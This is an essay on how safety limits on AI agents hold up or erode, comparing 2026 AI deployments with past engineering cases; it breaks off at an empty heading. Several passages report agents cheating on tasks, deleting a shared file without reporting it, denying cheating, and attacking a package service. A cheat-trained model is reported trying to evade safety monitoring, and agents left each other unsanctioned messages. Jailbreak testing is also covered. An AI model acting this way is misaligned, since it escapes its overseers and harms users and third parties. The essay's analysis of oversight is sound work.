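Outside testers can check more reliably than developers whether good behaviour carries over to new conditions, provided the testers keep their questions secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

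GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

These companies' training against cheating may well have carried over to scenarios they hadn't seen. The ranking can't establish that, because a model that is good at recognising tests would also score well. There were also only 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

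Models may cheat more on harder tasks. In July, the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not acknowledge cheating when asked.

The tracker is worth watching on the assumption that small-scale cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic has tested part of that assumption by teaching a model to cheat.

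### What a model learned from 80 flawed tasks

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks open to cheating. In one simulated security incident, based on the break-in at Hugging Face, the model had a task it couldn't complete honestly. It could get the answer only by taking over a package service, uploading a malicious dataset and stealing a password-like token. Anthropic made each step easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

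The model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Eight of Anthropic's production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, never did. In another test, the model trained to cheat repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

The margin of error on the 38%, from about 26% to 52%, suggests around 50 runs. If each production model also had about 50 runs, its true attack rate could be as high as about 6% even with no attacks observed. Another language model made up the results of the agent's actions, so these tests share the weakness of the replications. The trained model may have been more willing to attack because it had noticed that the results weren't real.

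Useful training can also carry over in unwanted ways. OpenAI trains some agents to work together using a collaboration tool, and believes this is why agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages in the package service. Similarly, if the supplier trains the refund agent to learn from past cases, the agent might copy a mistaken refund from one customer to the next.

### The same model in a different setting

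In OpenAI's test of attacks on infrastructure, adding ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold without changing the model. A test score therefore describes a model in a particular setting. If the refund agent's supplier reports a low failure rate, the shop needs to know which prompt and tools the supplier used. It should repeat the test with its own prompt and tools, and again whenever it rewrites the prompt.

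OpenAI designed this test after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It changed the software and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour was to begin with. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, the model would still attack something in one run in 200.

Prompts alone seem to have a smaller and less dependable effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the methods shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23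 tasks per prompt.

The choice of tasks also affects whether test results carry over. OpenAI's models had never beforehand solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the break-in. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A safety test with only solvable tasks would have missed most of the trouble. For the shop, a comparable task might be a claim that the agent can't settle because the courier's records are missing.

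### Predicting failures before release

Developers could best settle the disagreement by predicting failure rates before release and comparing them with the rates seen in use. Suppose a developer predicts that its coding agent will exceed its permissions in one run out of 10,000, and files that prediction with an outside body such as METR. After release, reviewers examine 100,000 randomly chosen runs. If the prediction is right, they should find about ten failures, and usually between 4 and 17. If they found 100, the developer's tests would have missed something important.

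The developer should make separate predictions for different prompts, tools and types of task. Outsiders should choose some of the settings after training has finished, so the developer can't train on near-copies of them.

Reviewers would also need to know how many failures they miss. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. A count of failures could therefore depend more on the monitor than on the model. Reviewers could plant known failures among the runs and see how many the monitor catches. If it caught half of them, they would double its count of the other failures.

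Companies have started to publish some of the evidence needed to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions from both its tests and its own staff's use of Claude. Readers can work out how often such actions occur only if a company also publishes how many runs it searched.

Companies could reasonably use test results to decide how much access to give an agent if predictions for several generations of models came within a factor of two or three of the real rates, including in settings chosen by outsiders. If predictions were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, the shop would do better to assume it doesn't know how its agent handles novel requests.

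This method works only for failures common enough to count. For a catastrophe that should never happen in a model's lifetime, a company would have to extrapolate from milder failures, and would need separate evidence that preventing the mild ones through training also prevents the severe ones.

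## Economic pressure to widen access

A company that knew exactly how often its agent fails would still have to decide how much access to give it, and most of the pressure is towards giving more. Suppose the shop lets its refund agent read customers' full purchase histories so that it can spot people who claim too often. The shop benefits within days, while a leak may never happen, and customers would suffer most of the harm if it did. Nobody can count the accidents that narrower access prevented, so a manager has no figure to weigh against the hours that wider access saves.

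### How a safer model can cause larger losses

A simple model, made up for illustration and not taken from any published work, shows where this can lead. Suppose a company runs refund agents for many shops. Let A be the number of customer accounts its agent can reach, p the chance that the agent fails badly in a given year, and c the loss per account if it does. The expected loss is then pcA. Let the gain from access be 2k√A, where k measures how valuable access is. The square root means that each extra account adds less than the one before, because the company connects its most valuable accounts first. The company chooses A to maximise:

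2k√A − pcA

One more account adds k/√A to the gain and pc to the expected loss. The company keeps adding accounts until these are equal, which happens when:

A = (k/pc)²

The expected loss is then k²/(pc), which rises as the failure rate p falls. If better training cuts p to a tenth of its previous value, the company gives the agent a hundred times as much access and the expected loss rises tenfold.

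With k and c both at £100, the figures are:

| Situation | Accounts | Yearly gain | Expected yearly loss | Loss if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 10,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | £1 million |
| p = 0.1%, company chooses freely | 1,000,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100 million |
| p = 0.1%, access capped at 10,000 accounts | 10,000 | £20,000 | £1,000 | £1 million |
| p = 0.1%, company pays half of any loss | 4,000,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400 million |

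After the improvement, the company's expected net gain rises from £10,000 to £100,000 a year, so it isn't being careless. If it could pay for every loss, nobody else would be worse off. But a company that makes £100,000 a year from an agent probably can't pay £100 million when the agent fails.

A cap on access reverses the result. With the agent limited to 10,000 accounts, the tenfold improvement cuts the expected loss tenfold. But the improvement also makes the cap more expensive. Before the improvement, the cap cost nothing because the company would have chosen 10,000 accounts anyway. Afterwards, the company makes £19,000 a year with the cap and would make £100,000 without it. Better models therefore increase the pressure to widen access, even if everyone is as careful as before.

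If the company pays only a share s of any loss, it chooses A = (k/spc)², and the total expected loss becomes k²/(s²pc). A company that pays half chooses four times as much access as one that pays the full loss. The expected loss is also four times as large, which equals the whole gain. If the company pays less than half, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and people as a whole would be better off without the agent.

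The hundredfold figure depends on the square-root assumption. If every doubling of access were worth the same amount, a tenfold safer model would get ten times the access and the expected loss would stay the same. If more access stopped adding value at some point, as it does for a shop whose agent only needs the shop's own orders, a safer model would mean smaller losses. The worrying result applies best to general-purpose assistants, which can always benefit from access to another account.

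### Permission requests in Claude Code

Anthropic's engineers wrote in May 2026 that Claude routinely had access they would have refused it a year earlier. The company says this access has made its developers more productive. It also says that as agents take on the work of a person or a team, a business gives up more by not using them, until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption".

That is how a company in the model would reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic's expected loss has risen, because Anthropic gives no figures for how much rarer failures have become or how much more damage a single failure could do. If failures became ten times rarer while the possible damage grew fivefold, the expected loss would halve.

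Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Within weeks, the company saw signs of approval fatigue, which weakens human supervision because people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have approved 99%. But a user who approved 93% of requests at random would stop only 7% of the harmful ones. A company could measure attention better by planting harmful requests and checking how many of them users approve.

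Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox. Inside it, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but by default it can't use the network. Permission requests fell by 84%. The network block limited what the agent could do with its added freedom to change files.

Anthropic later added auto mode, in which a classifier decides on most commands in place of the user. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted. That is far better than a user who approves 93% of commands without looking, though perhaps worse than a careful user. However, people turn on auto mode to leave the agent working unattended. If the agent does five and a half times as much work as a result, as many overeager actions will get through as with the inattentive user. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer inside a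 sandbox and warns against using it to replace the sandbox.

Supervision can also weaken without any change to the product. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users, though they interrupt it more. They watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become less effective as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

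### Moving parts of Claude Cowork outside the virtual machine

Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom couldn't judge a computer command if shown one. Anthropic therefore began with a fixed boundary, running the whole agent inside a virtual machine. However, Cowork stopped working completely whenever the virtual machine failed to start.

Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its decisions, outside the virtual machine, so Claude can still answer the user and help fix the fault. The code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

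Anthropic also moved local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some had to run outside it anyway to connect to programs such as databases. The company now treats connectors like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

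Anthropic's argument about the main loop is plausible, but it is based on the design, not on published results from attacks on the new arrangement. The change to the connectors more clearly loosens the restrictions, since the virtual machine no longer limits what they do. Neither change was reckless, and better auditing is a security benefit. But Anthropic made both mainly to keep the product working, and a company that makes enough such changes can end up with a much weaker boundary than the one it first tested.

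### Dots and Muse

Personal agents show how quickly the normal level of access can change. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could control a web browser and work with files. OpenAI acknowledged that it brought "more risks", according to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025). ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* explains that the agent asked permission before consequential actions, needed active supervision to send an email, and refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI also launched it with memory off, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

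Fourteen months later, OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that keep working after their owner leaves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and transfers information between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. In one demonstration, a Dot detected that its owner was working through dinner, suggested two meals, and waited for approval before ordering one.

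OpenAI kept some limits. Dots use read-only tools for unprompted research, and owners can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. Owners still handle tasks such as changing a password themselves. Each user's settings now partly determine which other actions need approval, and experience with Claude Code suggests that many people will tire of being asked.

Dots came out a few weeks after Meta launched a rival called Muse. Both can use their owner's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). An agent that can read an inbox and send messages has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since anyone can email it hidden instructions.

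People often have to grant more access than they want to. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a review of the 2025 agent, notes that nobody wants to hand over full access but that many tasks are impossible without it. It also quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who had found the same problem with human assistants because so few existing systems "support intermediate permissions". The reviewer logged the agent in to LinkedIn once, with a password and a code sent by phone, and it was still logged in almost an hour later.

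People other than owners and AI companies also bear some of the risk. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when the user connects an account. For example, a friend who emailed a medical result to the owner of a Dot never agreed to let an agent read it. In the model, s is less than one because other people bear part of the risk.

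On December 2, OpenAI made Dots available to people who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited improved efficiency, a reason related to computing costs. The previous, higher price was never a safety measure, but it limited how many people the agents could affect.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after it delayed the GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, so the two decisions are consistent. They show that a company can be cautious about releasing a new model while greatly expanding what an existing one can reach.

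### Claude Mythos from April to November 2026

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos is the best-documented case of a company widening access to a model that it had called too dangerous to release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Anthropic would give Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

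On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a general release of such capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which as far as it knew no AI developer had yet built. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

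A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to a company statement that Willison quoted.

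Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming work. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

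Anthropic then loosened Fable's safeguards in stages. On August 7, it changed the biology classifier to pass about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model. On September 1, it released Fable 5.1, which gave Claude Code users about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers.

The least restricted version is still available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security teams. By November, it was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes this as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

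### Erosion or evidence-based widening

The case for calling this erosion begins with the week between June 2 and June 9, when CyberScoop had just reported that Anthropic would not release such models to the public because it lacked good enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to show investors a new product.

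Until June, only about 200 approved organisations could use the model, and this restriction protected the public. The public version instead relied on classifiers, which are trained models and can be fooled.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it stated its condition for release in April and then worked to meet it. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The two June announcements also conflict less than they appear to. On June 2 Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later it released safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise, giving up most of the model's usefulness for biology and security. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

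Before the June 9 release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a success rate as high as one in about 330 hours of similar effort. After a public release, a thousand people trying for an hour each would put in about as many hours as the testers did. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It said that preventing all such techniques was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

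The June 2 expansion had a different weakness. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is strong evidence that access was useful but not that it was safe. The security requirements for new partners and two months without a public report of misuse give some reassurance, but they are much weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

The August change to the biology safeguards looks most like widening access based on evidence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The company didn't say how many the classifier missed. It said it had released the model before doing this work because waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months.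 The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a careful bet".

The September change to the cybersecurity safeguards is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that interruptions fell partly because the classifiers became more accurate and partly because Anthropic began allowing the model to look for software flaws, though not to write attacks that use them. Looking for flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, when the government shut it down. Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so Anthropic could fairly argue that the June order was an overreaction, but a stronger model can presumably find other flaws that weaker ones miss. Two outside organisations and Gray Swan tested the new safeguards before release, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

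Data retention is the clearest example of erosion. In June, Anthropic required all business customers of these models to let it keep their data for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a replacement in which customers would store the data themselves while automated checks ran on it. The replacement would not be ready until later in the autumn, but in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, even though it had called that safeguard necessary.

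Anthropic gathered evidence before most of these steps, and more than many companies publish, but it had no pass mark that outsiders could see in advance. The shop, by contrast, decided before its trial began that it would require 600 claims without a mistake. Anthropic's published condition was that the safeguards should be strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, and the company itself decided when they were. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic waited for enough evidence or accepted what it had by a planned release date.

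### Restrictions that make money

Economic pressure sometimes favours tighter limits. A tight sandbox spares people most of the approvals they would otherwise have to give, so it is in a company's own interest to build and maintain one.

A narrow interface can even bring in customers. Anthropic could sell Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, to far more customers because it had limited what they could get out of it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use the model to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't give the model their own instructions, such as to write an attack. A person has to approve each repair. Partner companies are building Mythos 5 into their security products in the same way.

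In the model above, a sandbox or narrow interface lowers c, the loss per unit of access, which has the same effect as lowering p. Companies that feel safe running one agent unattended may soon run hundreds. Only a limit on total loss or total use prevents this, such as the shop's £20,000 worst case or Waymo's cap on the miles its fleet may drive. Limits of this kind cost a growing business the most.

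### Liability, insurance, law and customers

Making companies pay for the harm their agents cause would bring s closer to one, so they would give the agents less access. Liability works badly when many people each suffer a small loss, because few of them will sue, or when nobody can trace a leak to a particular agent. It also can't recover more than a company has. If an agent causes a £100 million loss and the company is worth £5 million, the company can pay at most 5% of it.

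Insurance could help by charging the company for risk before anything goes wrong. With p at 0.1% and c at £100, a fair premium would be £0.10 per account per year, which the company would start paying when it connected the account. The insurer could also write a limit into the policy and refuse to pay claims if the company exceeded it. A manager who wanted to raise the limit would then have to persuade the insurer, which has no stake in the extra sales.

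But the insurer would have to know p. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, totaled across many companies, to support a figure of 0.1% a year. If all those companies used the same supplier's model, one flaw could affect them all at once, so their records would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent years.

Governments can act faster. The June order cut off everyone's access to two models within hours, including that of organisations that were repairing flaws. The order was based on nationality, which had little to do with the technique that Amazon had found. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such controls would better prepare a company for the next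 order but would not make its models harder to jailbreak.

General rules would have the advantage of binding competitors too. In the model, a company that keeps a cap gives up £81,000 a year, and in practice it may also lose customers to a rival without one. If every company had the same cap, customers could not switch to one with a looser limit. After the June dispute, Anthropic called for rules of this kind, written into law and applied equally to all developers of the most advanced models. It also promised to give the government earlier access to test its models and safeguards, though such a promise is easier to withdraw than a law.

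Many businesses want limits on agents that handle their own money and data. OpenAI sells them Presence, whose agents take approved actions and pass other cases to staff, and it leaves Dots switched off for large organisations until an administrator turns them on. But customers also complained about Fable's classifiers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A business loses time when its harmless work is blocked, but it isn't the one harmed if the model helps someone attack a hospital. Customers are therefore likely to defend the restrictions that protect them and press to remove those that protect other people.

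## How past operating restrictions have lasted

Engineers and regulators limited where dangerous machines could operate long before anyone sold an AI agent. Some of those limits lasted only a few years, often because they burdened different people from the ones they protected. Others have lasted for decades, or loosened only as evidence came in.

### Rasmussen and Vaughan on how limits wear away

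Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured everyday work as a space with three edges: bankruptcy, more work than staff will accept, and an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones and staff favour the easier ones, so work moves away from the first two edges and towards the third.

This can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk. Suppose a clerk at the shop skips the sample check of refunds on a busy Friday. The £50 cap still limits the loss, so nothing bad happens, and the clerk skips the check again. A programmer who believes that staff check the refunds, meanwhile, sees less need for the cap. Rasmussen thought layered defences tend to decay this way when cost pressure dominates, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. One of his examples was the ferry that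 capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made savings in the ship's loading, timetable and docking procedure, and none of them could see the combined effect.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps promoting them. He preferred to show people exactly where the boundary of safe operation was and let them learn to work near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't measure how many real organisations drift.

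In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which engineers discussed the danger openly for years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the book popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which departures from a safety standard become ordinary.

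The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring damage. When hot gas first eroded a ring, engineers analysed the joint and concluded that it could tolerate the damage. Later erosion then counted as expected. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's record of acceptable damage to "an elastic waistband", because it stretched further each time a flight with worse damage ended safely. NASA lowered the joint's official risk rating, and in the month before Challenger's final launch it closed the problem in its tracking system.

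Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this seemed reasonable at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one without, so the engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Severe damage came from freak conditions that nobody expected to recur, such as three record-cold nights on the launch pad in January 1985. Milder damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. Following NASA's rules also made the managers more confident.

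Vaughan's account is a warning to anyone who plans to loosen limits on the basis of evidence. NASA had evidence and a formal review before every launch, but most of the evidence was that earlier flights had come back. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew, and 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. NASA also had not set a level of O-ring erosion at which it would stop flying. The shop would make the same mistake if it raised its cap because nothing much had gone wrong at £50.

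NASA reformed its safety system after Challenger, but budget cuts and management decisions undid some of the changes. The programmes still funded the safety offices that oversaw them. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia to falling foam, which it had also come to treat as routine.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could fire a weak electron beam directly at the patient or a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient got a massive overdose.

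Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented radiation overdoses whatever the computer did. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of their function. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The company later cited 2,700 hours of use as testing. Even if the machine had run that long without a failure, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less than about once in 900 hours.

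AECL installed 11 machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. One of the software faults involved a counter that went up by one each time the program ran a certain routine. When the counter was at zero, the program did not check the turntable's position. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If an operator pressed a button at that instant, the beam turned on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

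Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, contained the same software error that caused two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. This comparison is unusually good evidence for the value of a restriction, because accidents rarely come so close to a controlled experiment.

After the second overdose, a consultant and the Canadian government asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable. AECL changed some switches instead and announced that the machine was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", though it had never established what caused the accident. Four more overdoses followed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told AECL that the machine needed a hardware interlock on the turntable, and that hospitals should stop using the machine for routine treatment until it was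 fixed.

Hardware safeguards are not a permanent solution. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups. The shop's cap is also software, though it is at least separate from the agent.

### Industrial control systems and the internet

The computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories were designed for private networks. Many of their standard protocols, such as Modbus (1979), have no passwords, because anyone who could send a command was already inside the building. This isolation was in effect an operating restriction, though few operators had written it down as one.

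Managers then wanted live production figures in the office, and suppliers wanted to fix equipment without travelling. Each connection added for these purposes was useful and looked small. In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's national cybersecurity centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments his staff had never found a control network fully separate from the company's business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two. Many of the operators presumably believed their control networks were isolated.

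The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a firewall that would have blocked the Slammer worm in January 2003. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the worm entered through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, so nobody was in danger. The case fits Rasmussen's theory, since whoever installed the contractor's line broke the isolation without causing any visible problem.

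In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to protect their critical digital systems from attack, and many installed data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. Office staff can still receive data from the plant, but nobody can send a command back through the diode. Water utilities had no equivalent federal rule. In 2023 attackers took over controllers at several American water utilities. Some of the controllers were connected to the open internet and still used the factory password, 1111.

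A determined attacker can get into even a truly isolated network. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, could spread by USB stick to networks with no internet connection.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI dominates the consumer drone market. In 2013 it began fitting its drones with geofencing, software that compares a drone's GPS position with a map and stops the drone from flying into places such as airports and prisons. No law required this. By 2015, DJI was letting users with verified accounts unlock some of the zones themselves (Fortune, 2015).

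Drone pilots needed DJI's permission to fly in the more sensitive zones, and its staff reviewed every request. The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes* reports more than a million requests in 2024. DJI (2025) pointed out that a pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then have to wait for DJI, a delay that affected emergency services most. No other manufacturer enforced such zones. On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore.

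DJI knew exactly how much work the limit caused but had no count of the flights the limit had prevented. It loosened the zones in stages, starting with several European countries a year earlier. It said that Europe had shown "no evidence of increased risk" but published no figures with that claim. DJI could perhaps have kept the limit and linked it to the FAA's approval system, so that official permission unlocked the drone automatically.

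Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" in a post quoted by IDGA, a defence events company. ASSURE, a research alliance that works for the FAA, also thought the change raised safety concerns. DJI's current head of policy, Adam Welsh, told The Verge that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", according to DroneXL (2025). That is true, but most people who fly near airports by mistake aren't bad actors.

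The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* collects reports from pilots, police and the public. The first quarter is the best comparison, because people fly more in summer. The Debrief gives 327 reports for January to March 2024 and 411 for the same months of 2025, just after DJI's change. This 26% rise is not enough to show that the change increased sightings, because the rise did not last. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than before the change. Second-quarter reports were nearly level, at 617 in 2025 and 601 in 2026.

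These numbers rule out only a large and lasting jump in reports. Many sightings turn out to be mistaken, some of the drones are not DJI's, and the geofence stayed in place until pilots installed the update. A few days before the change, the old system did not stop a DJI drone from flying in airspace the FAA had restricted, where it hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

### OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3

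OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, a service that lets other companies' programs send text to the model and get text back. Developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch. It was particularly wary of open-ended chatbots. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, had customers who used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with people who had died. OpenAI cut off his access in September 2021 after he refused its conditions.

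Two months later, on November 18, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list and said its progress on safeguards had made this possible. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) lists a free content filter, reviews before launch and monitoring for misuse as safeguards. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had not solved the problem of toxic output and expected to allow more uses over time. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* says it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review every project.

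OpenAI soon dropped the reviews, in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. By then it had already released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot that anyone with an email address could use. In 2026, Anthropic similarly replaced restricted access with classifiers when it opened a Mythos-class model to the public.

Seventeen months of supervised use had given OpenAI real evidence about misuse. It had worried most about political disinformation, but it wrote in 2022 that the misuse it found was more varied and included spam for dubious medical products. However, OpenAI published neither a rate of misuse nor a threshold above which it would have kept the waiting list. It also faced new competition, as the Israeli company AI21 had opened a model of similar size to developers in August 2021.

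Nothing disastrous followed, as far as anyone knows. This supports the decision only weakly, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence. It also suggests that the original limits may have been stricter than GPT-3 needed.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

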